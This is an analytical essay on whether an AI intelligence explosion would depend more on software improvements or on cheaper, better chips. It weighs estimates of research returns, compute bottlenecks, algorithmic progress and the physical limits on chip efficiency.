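Chip production has the highest odds, with the least measurement to support them. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles their output, which gives an r of 1 before any improvement in the robots themselves. Even slight improvements would push r above 1. Scarce raw materials would pull it down, but the authors argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. This reasoning is fairly convincing if robots do every job, but much less so if they do nearly every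 job, because the number of people available for the remaining work would limit how fast the factories could multiply.

To combine the loops, Davidson and colleagues add their r values, because the gains from each loop multiply together in effective compute. For instance, if doubling research input doubles software 0.6 times and chip quality 0.7 times, it doubles effective compute 1.3 times, and progress accelerates even though neither loop would accelerate it alone. They put the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

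These odds are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that software or chip technology would accelerate by itself would already be about 83%. But the loops could fail for the same reasons. If extra compute does not produce extra intelligence, both hardware loops weaken, and if extra intelligence does not help much with research, all three weaken. The authors therefore think very fast acceleration and no acceleration at all are both more likely than separate estimates for each loop would suggest.

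### How far the loops could run

An explosion also requires enough room for improvement. If chips were within a factor of ten of the best possible, progress could speed up for only about three doublings. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much each feedback loop could increase effective compute before reaching those limits.

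For software, they estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training the first AI to match top human experts might take 10²⁹, so learning as efficiently as a person would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 for improving on human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, learn partly from poor material, and have brains that evolution produced by blind search. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13, though their main paper usually gives 12. One reader found 13 implausible because evolution has probably already refined how children learn in their first years. The reply was that the figure describes the ultimate physical limit, and that evolution had not necessarily come close to it.

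The six orders of magnitude for chips come from a theoretical limit on energy efficiency, and present technology accounts for only about two of them. The estimate for production is based on how much energy AI could use. It assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity, estimated at 0.1% to 0.3%, could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000, so the total increase would be 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire output from space would add another nine.

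OscarD considered the production estimate well grounded, since scientists know how much energy the sun gives off, but called the other two "super speculative". Even for production, only the energy supply is well known. Nobody knows whether people or robots could build enough chips to use it all.

Another reader objected to measuring chip technology by energy efficiency, arguing that chip prices currently limit AI more than energy supply does, and that cheaper manufacturing could add a few more orders of magnitude. The authors agreed. They had chosen energy efficiency to get a clean figure, and still thought their combined estimate for chip technology and production was right.

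Together, the three loops could increase effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently improved capability about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. If that continued, software could supply about four such steps, chip technology two and chip production about two more. Each hardware loop has less room for growth than software, but their four combined steps would still transform AI if capability kept rising with compute.

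With so much room for improvement, progress might eventually become extremely fast. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute could double every day or so at the theoretical limit, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. They point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and hence their total brain power, in about a day. They add that a general-purpose chip might take longer to make than a fly's brain, which cannot run arbitrary programs.

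Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose own scenario has AI speeding up research a million-fold, replied on the forum that an example of something this fast sets a lower bound on the maximum speed, not an upper one. He also noted that the two figures measure different things, since Davidson and colleagues compare future progress with today's, while he compares research with AI to research without it at the same future date. The fly example is a very loose guide to chipmaking. It shows that physics permits fast copying of some computing machinery, but nobody has a design for a chip factory that could copy itself in a day.

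### Three ways it could unfold

The authors describe three scenarios that they consider fairly plausible, without giving odds for any of them.

In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress. Growth speeds up only after robots take over chip production, and at first AI advances no faster than it did between 2020 and 2024. Progress then accelerates until effective compute doubles in a few months or less. This scenario depends entirely on hardware and suggests that an explosion could be well under way before its speed looked unusual.

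The bumpy scenario begins with a software explosion that slows after about a thousandfold gain. The hardware loops pick up later, slowly at first, but eventually become very fast. Someone watching only the software could easily mistake the lull for the end of the explosion.

In the rapid scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking, so the hardware loops start before the software loop has noticeably slowed. Software would have caused the explosion, and hardware would greatly extend it.

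The kind of explosion would also affect who controlled it. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely one or more American companies. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and construction firms as well as chip factories, so the authors expect more countries to share the resulting power. They think China and the Gulf states could play large parts because these countries can expand industry quickly.

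### Partial automation and human limits

Chip engineers rely heavily on software that needs a lot of computing power, and better chips run that software more efficiently, so chip design already involves a kind of feedback. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses this as an example of feedback that fades in practice, because it has not led to explosive progress in the chip industry.

The formula helps to explain why if better chips speed up only part of the research. Suppose research input rises as A^s, where A is the quality of chips and s is less than 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(s − 1/r), so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/s. If s is 0.1, doubling the quality of chips adds only about 7% to research input, and r has to be above 10. The history of chip design is therefore good evidence that faster tools are not enough, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces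 the engineers, which would raise s. But s could stay low for a long time if people kept doing a few essential tasks, and factories would then have the same problem.

The essay also points out that research has to pay for itself. If a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets, and $5 million of research makes the process 3% more efficient, the firm saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the money. A firm that spent $100 billion a year would save $3 billion a year from the same improvement, so the objection is weaker for a business as large as AI chipmaking. But the formula assumes that research grows with chip quality, and in practice that requires investors to keep funding it.

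Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation, war and public opposition when they estimate the odds of acceleration. They say these human bottlenecks make the real likelihood lower, but don't say by how much. The omission probably matters most for chip production, the loop with the highest odds, because factories, mines and power stations need land, permits and local consent. If a government took two years to approve each new factory, each cycle of the loop would take at least two years longer, even though the returns to research would be unchanged.

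## The case that software matters more than cheaper chips

An intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would need no new factories or permits, because companies would already own the chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They present it as an answer to people who doubt that AI could build better chips fast enough. Hardware might still matter, depending on how much computing the research itself needs.

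### Hardware-limited and software-limited arrival

The position grew out of a reply to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. According to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), all three expected computing to become cheaper than a brain within decades and the software to follow within about twenty years. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) accepted the hardware forecast but found that better hardware had only weakly improved AI in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights that have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

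If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, so an intelligence explosion can begin only as fast as chipmakers supply more hardware. If software is the limit, more computing power than the AI needs will build up before researchers find the missing idea. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, means the explosion can be sudden. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, reached the same conclusion about speed. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

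The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but it assumes that building a human-level AI takes about as much computing as running one. Training takes far more, so a developer with barely enough chips to train such a model would be able to run many copies of it. The jump that Shulman and Sandberg expected if the software arrived late could therefore also happen if it arrived early.

### What the returns to research imply

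A large machine workforce would speed up software progress at first. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r, the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r is 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The two ends of that range imply very different rates of progress. These examples assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month once AI does all the research. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes about 61% as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes two and a half months. If r is 1.2, the central estimate, each takes 89% as long, and the same gain takes a little over six months. If r is 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, so software would improve eightfold in the first year, but the fourth doubling would take nearly two years and the tenth more than 900. Cutting the central estimate by one-sixth would bring r down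 to the threshold of 1, where doublings would stop getting faster.

Chan and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

Nobody has seen such a loop sustain itself yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback is now. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On the paper's rough calculation, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per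 point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think this figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which take compute. Researchers seldom know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a company gained a million machine researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for compute. As the easy discoveries ran out, each new one would also take more experiments.

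Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. A standard formula is

research output = [½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

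Here K is compute for experiments and L is the number of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table gives illustrative results for a million times as many researchers. Its last column shows what would happen if the company then got ten times as much compute for experiments.

| σ | Output with a million times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers | Further gain from ten times the compute |
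|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 times | None | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1,000 times | None | 3.2 times |
| 0.83 | 24 times | 32 times | 8.4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 5 times | 9.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |

The bottom row is like a project that needs six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Even if the thinking were instant, the experiments would still take six months, so the project could go at most twice as fast.

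In the top row, hardware matters little because extra chips for experiments add almost nothing. With σ at 0.83, a software explosion could go a long way before a shortage of compute limited it, and after that its speed would depend on the supply of chips. In the bottom two rows, the ceiling is so low that whether an explosion happens depends on adding more compute. Critics at Epoch AI proposed a σ of 0.7, which comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that at this value a software-only explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

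### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They start from an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ × Aᵠ × Fᵏ

F is research effort, which combines compute and researchers as in the formula above. The exponent φ represents how present algorithms affect the search for better ones, k (at most 1) allows for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so a higher A also raises F.

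If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + k is greater than 1 (equivalently, r > 1). If σ is below 1, F hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1, so a high r is not enough. Whitfill and Wu find a φ that high fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion unaided. Davidson reduced his estimate of r to allow for fixed compute, but a single reduction is right only if σ is 1. With a lower σ, the returns keep shrinking as the number of researchers grows.

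Whitfill and Wu used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to compare each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace compute very well. Their other model counts experiments near the scale of the company's largest training runs, because small experiments may not show what works in a large model. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

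The answers differ because compute became cheaper while experiments at the frontier became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment of frontier size costs ten times as much. AI companies responded to the real trends by devoting more of their budgets to compute. In the baseline model, this was substitution toward compute as it became cheaper, while in the other model, companies spent more because frontier experiments had become more expensive and they couldn't do without them.

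Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues put OpenAI's compute for experiments that year at nine times its compute for final training runs, though the two figures may use different definitions of research compute. An error in the assumed ratio would not distort the estimates if it were constant, but could if the true ratio changed over the decade, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Their assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's very close fit to the data is not evidence for it.

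The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49 if the data begin in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the most important threshold in their theory.

### Replies to the objection

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), published a few months earlier, lists replies. One is that in studies of ordinary industries the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Another is that those studies measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing all of a company's researchers with people as good as its best would make progress six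 times as fast. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but the first applies equally to 2.58.

Forethought also argued that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, the same improvement also makes the company's best AI model more capable, so an experiment close to the frontier still uses the same share of the chips. Forethought's argument therefore works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the models they are trying to improve. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but nobody knows whether this will keep working as the most advanced AI models grow.

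The historical evidence seems to support Forethought. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. Forethought argued that if those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it has not.

On balance, Forethought put σ between 0.83 and 1, partly because it thought it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. That tenfold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. With σ in this range, limited compute would do little to slow an explosion until AI researchers were doing about 100,000 times as much thinking as human researchers. Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

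Whitfill and Wu have since joined Cunningham and colleagues, who doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments. They would rather measure directly how much each improvement in AI raises research output. To do this, they need companies to disclose how they divide their research spending. There are no public data on the share that goes to running AI researchers.

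### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Forethought's historical reply assumes that past progress in algorithms came from research, but some of it may have come from growth in compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind this gain.

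Gundlach and colleagues began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its newer components for older ones, such as an earlier optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers in training). After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even after they added published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

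They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This trend, extended to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² FLOP, implies that the switch to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing a budget between larger models and more data multiplies that gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360 times. The two large changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's better algorithms may have improved efficiency by about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's Law would have delivered over ten years.

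This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The result is also sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, although the two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning and from models trained to reason at length before they answer.

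The finding suggests that past rates of progress overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. The transformer's advantage grew from about 77 times at 2017 scale to several hundred times at 2023 scale because of larger budgets, not a new discovery. This dependence on scale would also help explain why measured progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, which weakens Forethought's argument from history. Davidson's estimate of r includes a deduction for gains that depend on larger hardware, but its central value is only 1.2, so a slightly larger deduction would remove the acceleration. Software progress could still continue if compute stopped growing, since a company with an enormous fixed stock of chips could get the full benefit of the next invention as important as the transformer.

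Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an invention that works well at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so researchers short of compute could overlook it. Cheaper chips would then matter because they could let a company run more large experiments, whereas Moravec counted the computing needed to run a mind. Cheaper chips increase the number of large experiments only if the company's training runs grow more slowly than its total compute.

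## The case that chips are running out of room to improve

The arguments for hardware all assume that engineers, human or artificial, can still improve chips a great deal. Tim Dettmers (2025) denies this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for making AI models work with lower-precision numbers. He argues that AI chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since gained only from features that engineers can add once. He thinks a superintelligence would not help much because it would face the same physical limits as human engineers.

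### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers points out that computation is physical, so a chip has to bring numbers together before it can multiply them. Multiplication has improved much faster than data movement as transistors have shrunk. Chips keep small data stores called caches close to the arithmetic circuits. The bigger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower, because signals have to travel farther. According to Dettmers, memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. A designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic on one, but could not supply it with data.

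The energy figures support him. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy of one 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80,000, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. A chip can spread this energy over more arithmetic by using each number many times before fetching the next. Training allows a lot of this reuse, but answering one user allows much less, because the chip has to read through much of the model again for every word or so it produces.

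Memory has also fallen behind arithmetic in speed. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine reported that arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold in twenty years, but the rate at which main memory delivers data only 30-fold. If that continued, the essay estimated, developers could increase training compute no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. We can't tell from the name how much compute was used to train it, but the forecast now looks far too pessimistic. The essay had mentioned the likely solutions, which were to stack memory in layers beside the processor and to write software that reads memory less often.

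### Gains that come only once

Dettmers accepts that each generation of AI chips has been better than the last. He attributes the gains to 16-bit numbers, circuits built specially for multiplying tables of numbers, stacked memory, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Each of these features can improve a chip only once.

Dettmers's argument is strong on precision. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 made chips about eight times faster. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1, which would make them at most four times faster again. The practical gain would probably be smaller. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two, and a model with such coarse numbers may need to be larger to stay as accurate. Dettmers had studied which formats work best, and he concluded that any further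 change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he gives diminishing returns in this research as one reason he left the field in 2024.

Dettmers argues that the end of these gains matters because steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. For example, if each step up in capability takes ten times the compute, and chips deliver ten times as much compute per dollar between steps, every step costs the same, say $1 billion. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers believes that more compute still makes models better, but in December 2025 he expected further scaling to become physically infeasible in one or two years.

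### The weakening of the old cycle

There is also an economic argument that chips are running out of room to improve. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes a cycle that made computing cheaper for decades. Nearly everybody bought the same kind of general-purpose processor, and the sales paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers.

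General-purpose chips once improved so quickly that specialised ones were rarely worth designing. Between 2000 and 2004 their performance per dollar rose 48% a year. At that rate, they would overtake a specialised chip with a tenfold advantage in about six years. Since 2008 the rate has been below 10%, and at 10% the same advantage would last 24 years. Buyers with demanding work therefore switch to specialised chips, which leaves less money for general-purpose chips and slows their progress further. Making advanced chips has also become more expensive. Of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still doing so by 2018, when a new factory cost $7 billion and preparing a new generation of chips cost about another $7 billion.

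Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane, for uses that attract specialised chips, and a slow lane for everything else. AI is in the fast lane, so their argument does not imply that AI chips will soon stop improving. But it suggests that AI companies will have to pay for more of that improvement themselves, a cost that buyers of ordinary computers used to share. They have been willing to pay so far. If their spending fell, the cycle could reverse for AI chips too, with slower improvement reducing demand further. The gain from moving to specialised hardware also comes only once, which fits Dettmers's account.

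### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the AI cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference often uses less than 10%. Developers have also barely begun to train models with 4-bit numbers. Fu argues that existing models understate what current hardware makes possible, because developers trained them on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to show their full effect.

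Utilisation has real room to improve, but this gain, too, comes only once. Raising it from 20% to 60%, about the best that Asterisk reported for an earlier Nvidia chip, would triple the useful work. If chips normally become 1.4 times as efficient each year, that equals a little over three years of progress. Utilisation is low partly because of the problem Dettmers raises, since chips often sit idle waiting for data. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers emphasised the limits imposed by moving data, and Fu emphasised the gains available from better software. They disagree about how much of this idle time software can remove.

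Fu's point about larger clusters concerns the number of chips rather than their quality. A company that buys 100,000 chips gets more compute even if they are no better than last year's. Buying more chips could prolong scaling beyond Dettmers's deadline, but only if companies can keep paying for them.

### Which of the predictions have come due

Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 was wrong. As of October 2026, buyers have continued to get more computation for their money, though his explanation of the later gains may still be right.

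Dettmers also wrote that the last generation of significant improvement had already arrived. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, went into volume production in 2026. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports that its memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the Blackwell chip of 2024. That addresses the bottleneck Dettmers considers most important. But Rubin also draws about twice the power, so the improvement per watt is only 20% to 50%.

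The change in arithmetic per joule is harder to determine. Sharma's table lists fewer 4-bit operations per joule for Rubin than for Blackwell, but its Blackwell figures look inconsistent because they rise fivefold between 16 and 8 bits, where a doubling would be normal. Doubling the 16-bit figure twice gives about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule for Blackwell at 4 bits, compared with 2.5 × 10¹³ for Rubin. If that estimate is right, efficiency rose by about half in two years, whereas growth of 1.4 times a year would have nearly doubled it.

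Dettmers expected gains from better engineering of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Sharma says that Rubin's efficiency advantage appears mainly at the rack level, so those gains had not run out when Rubin arrived, though they still could in 2027. It is also too early to judge the prediction about scaling, which allowed one to two years, ending between December 2026 and December 2027. Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. No plateau has appeared, although better software may account for much of the improvement since then.

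### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy that ordinary computing needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased only one bit, that would be about 250 million times the theoretical minimum energy. But a multiplication takes many small steps, and the circuits erase intermediate results along the way, so the room left for improvement depends on how many bits each operation has to erase.

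The table gives illustrative answers. The last column assumes that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, roughly the recent pace. At that rate, an improvement of two orders of magnitude would take about 14 years, and six orders would take about 41.

| Assumed bit erasures per 16-bit operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Possible improvement on the H100 | Years to use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
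| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million times | 57 |
| 250 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 million times | 41 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 50,000 times | 32 |
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5,000 times | 25 |

Davidson and colleagues allow for six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology, which would correspond to about 250 bit erasures per operation. That may be too few for circuits like today's. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If that number grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in simple multiplication circuits, a 16-bit operation would need about 500 to 50,000 switches. At one erasure per switch, most of that range would allow less than six orders of magnitude of improvement.

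No working chip could reach even these limits, because erasing a bit at exactly the Landauer minimum would take infinitely long (Earley, 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*).

### The limits of present transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. A transistor that switched at the Landauer minimum would be unreliable because random heat could flip it, so they allow 10 to 350 times as much energy per switch. They then add the energy needed to charge the wires:

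energy in wires per operation = C × L × N × V²

Here C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Because V is squared, halving the voltage cuts this energy to a quarter. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate's range is 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, and errors become more common.

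Drawing many random combinations from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, which is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, and the ends of the range around 2034 and 2043.

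A factor of 200 is far from nothing, and it contradicts Dettmers's claim that digital computing is already close to its limits. But the estimate is meant as an upper bound, and it counts only the wires within the arithmetic circuits. It leaves out the long trips to main memory, which are exactly what Dettmers regards as the obstacle. The chip industry's own roadmap is also cautious. In 2022 it projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, enough to pack about 60% more transistors into the same area. (Names such as "3 nm" no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.)

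Much of the recent progress came from lower precision. Rubin's energy efficiency with 4-bit numbers is about 18 times the H100's with 16-bit numbers, but the limit is also 16 times as high for 4-bit numbers. Chips could therefore still improve about 190-fold before reaching that limit, almost as much as in 2022. The easy gains from lower precision are nearly gone, as Dettmers says, but most of the possible gain from better transistors and wires remains. Those improvements are harder to make, and Ho and colleagues' calculation doesn't show that anyone can make them at a reasonable price.

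Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips were free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy only about 11 times as much computing. If they were also 200 times as efficient, it would buy roughly 2,000 times as much, assuming electricity prices stayed the same and ignoring the cost of buildings and cooling. An explosion on present transistor technology would have to get most of its further growth from larger budgets, better software or cheaper electricity.

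### The brain as a proof of possibility

People who doubt that the limits are close often point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sceptics once used the same comparison. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the brain's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, and that chips would take about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, replied that Krauss's estimate implied at least 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, a single H100 could do as much arithmetic on 700 watts.

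Whether the brain shows that chips can become more efficient, and by how much, depends on the same uncertain estimate of its computing power. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about 36 times as efficient as an H100. At 10¹⁷, it is about 3,600 times as efficient, well beyond Ho and colleagues' range for present transistors. At 10¹³, the H100 is already more efficient. The brain is probably far from the physical limit. Sandberg cites a simple model in which each neuron loses about one bit of information per firing. Under that model, the Landauer minimum for a whole brain would be less than a billionth of a watt.

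The existence of brains doesn't show that silicon can match them. An undated forum comment under the name tim_dettmers argued that the brain packs computation far more densely than any chip ever will. A silicon structure that dense would overheat, and manufacturers already struggle to add even a few layers to memory without too many defects. This is a serious objection to copying the brain's structure in silicon, though AI may not need to copy it. Sandberg points out that sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour but a computer only microseconds, because the computer represents the items much more compactly. The brain shows that human-level thought is possible on 20 watts, but a different design might need much less power, or much more.

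### Other kinds of computer

If present transistors reach their limits, engineers could turn to other kinds of machines. Ho and colleagues exclude such machines from their estimate, so a working alternative could exceed the limit they estimated.

Reversible computers would avoid the Landauer limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate loses information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can recover most of the energy instead of releasing it as heat. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that such a machine could run any ordinary program without excessive memory.

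The saving requires slower circuits, because a circuit that switches more slowly wastes less energy. Earley calculates that reversible computers still outperform ordinary ones at almost every size. An ordinary computer can do useful work only as fast as heat escapes through its surface, so the total speed of a large spherical machine grows with the square of its radius, R². The speed of a reversible one can grow with R^2.5, so its advantage grows only with the square root of the radius, and increasing that advantage tenfold would require a machine a hundred times as wide. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) treats reversible logic as a way forward because conventional CMOS is "fast approaching practical limits", but nobody yet sells a reversible chip that competes with ordinary AI hardware.

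Splitting Infinity's blog essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* casts doubt on most of the alternatives. Analog computers represent numbers as continuous signals, and temperature changes and small manufacturing defects easily distort them. Most companies that tried to build analog computers failed or went back to digital circuits. Optical computers use light, but their components must be about as large as its wavelength, or 10 to 100 times the size of transistors. The essay still describes optics as the most promising alternative because one beam can carry many signals at once. Several optical start-ups have since switched to making links between conventional chips.

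That retreat may be more useful than it sounds, because faster links would address the problem of moving data. Computing in memory, which places many small arithmetic circuits next to the stored numbers, would also address it. Splitting Infinity calls this approach the "holy grail" for running AI models, but leaves open whether it would make delivering data more efficient. If it did, it would weaken Dettmers's argument more directly than shrinking transistors further would.

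Splitting Infinity forecasts that chip progress will end in perhaps 30 years, after decades of smaller refinements, which is much later than Dettmers predicts. If efficiency improved by only 15% a year over that period, at most half the recent rate, chips would end up about 66 times as efficient as they are today.

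## How much of the growth in compute comes from cheaper chips and how much from spending

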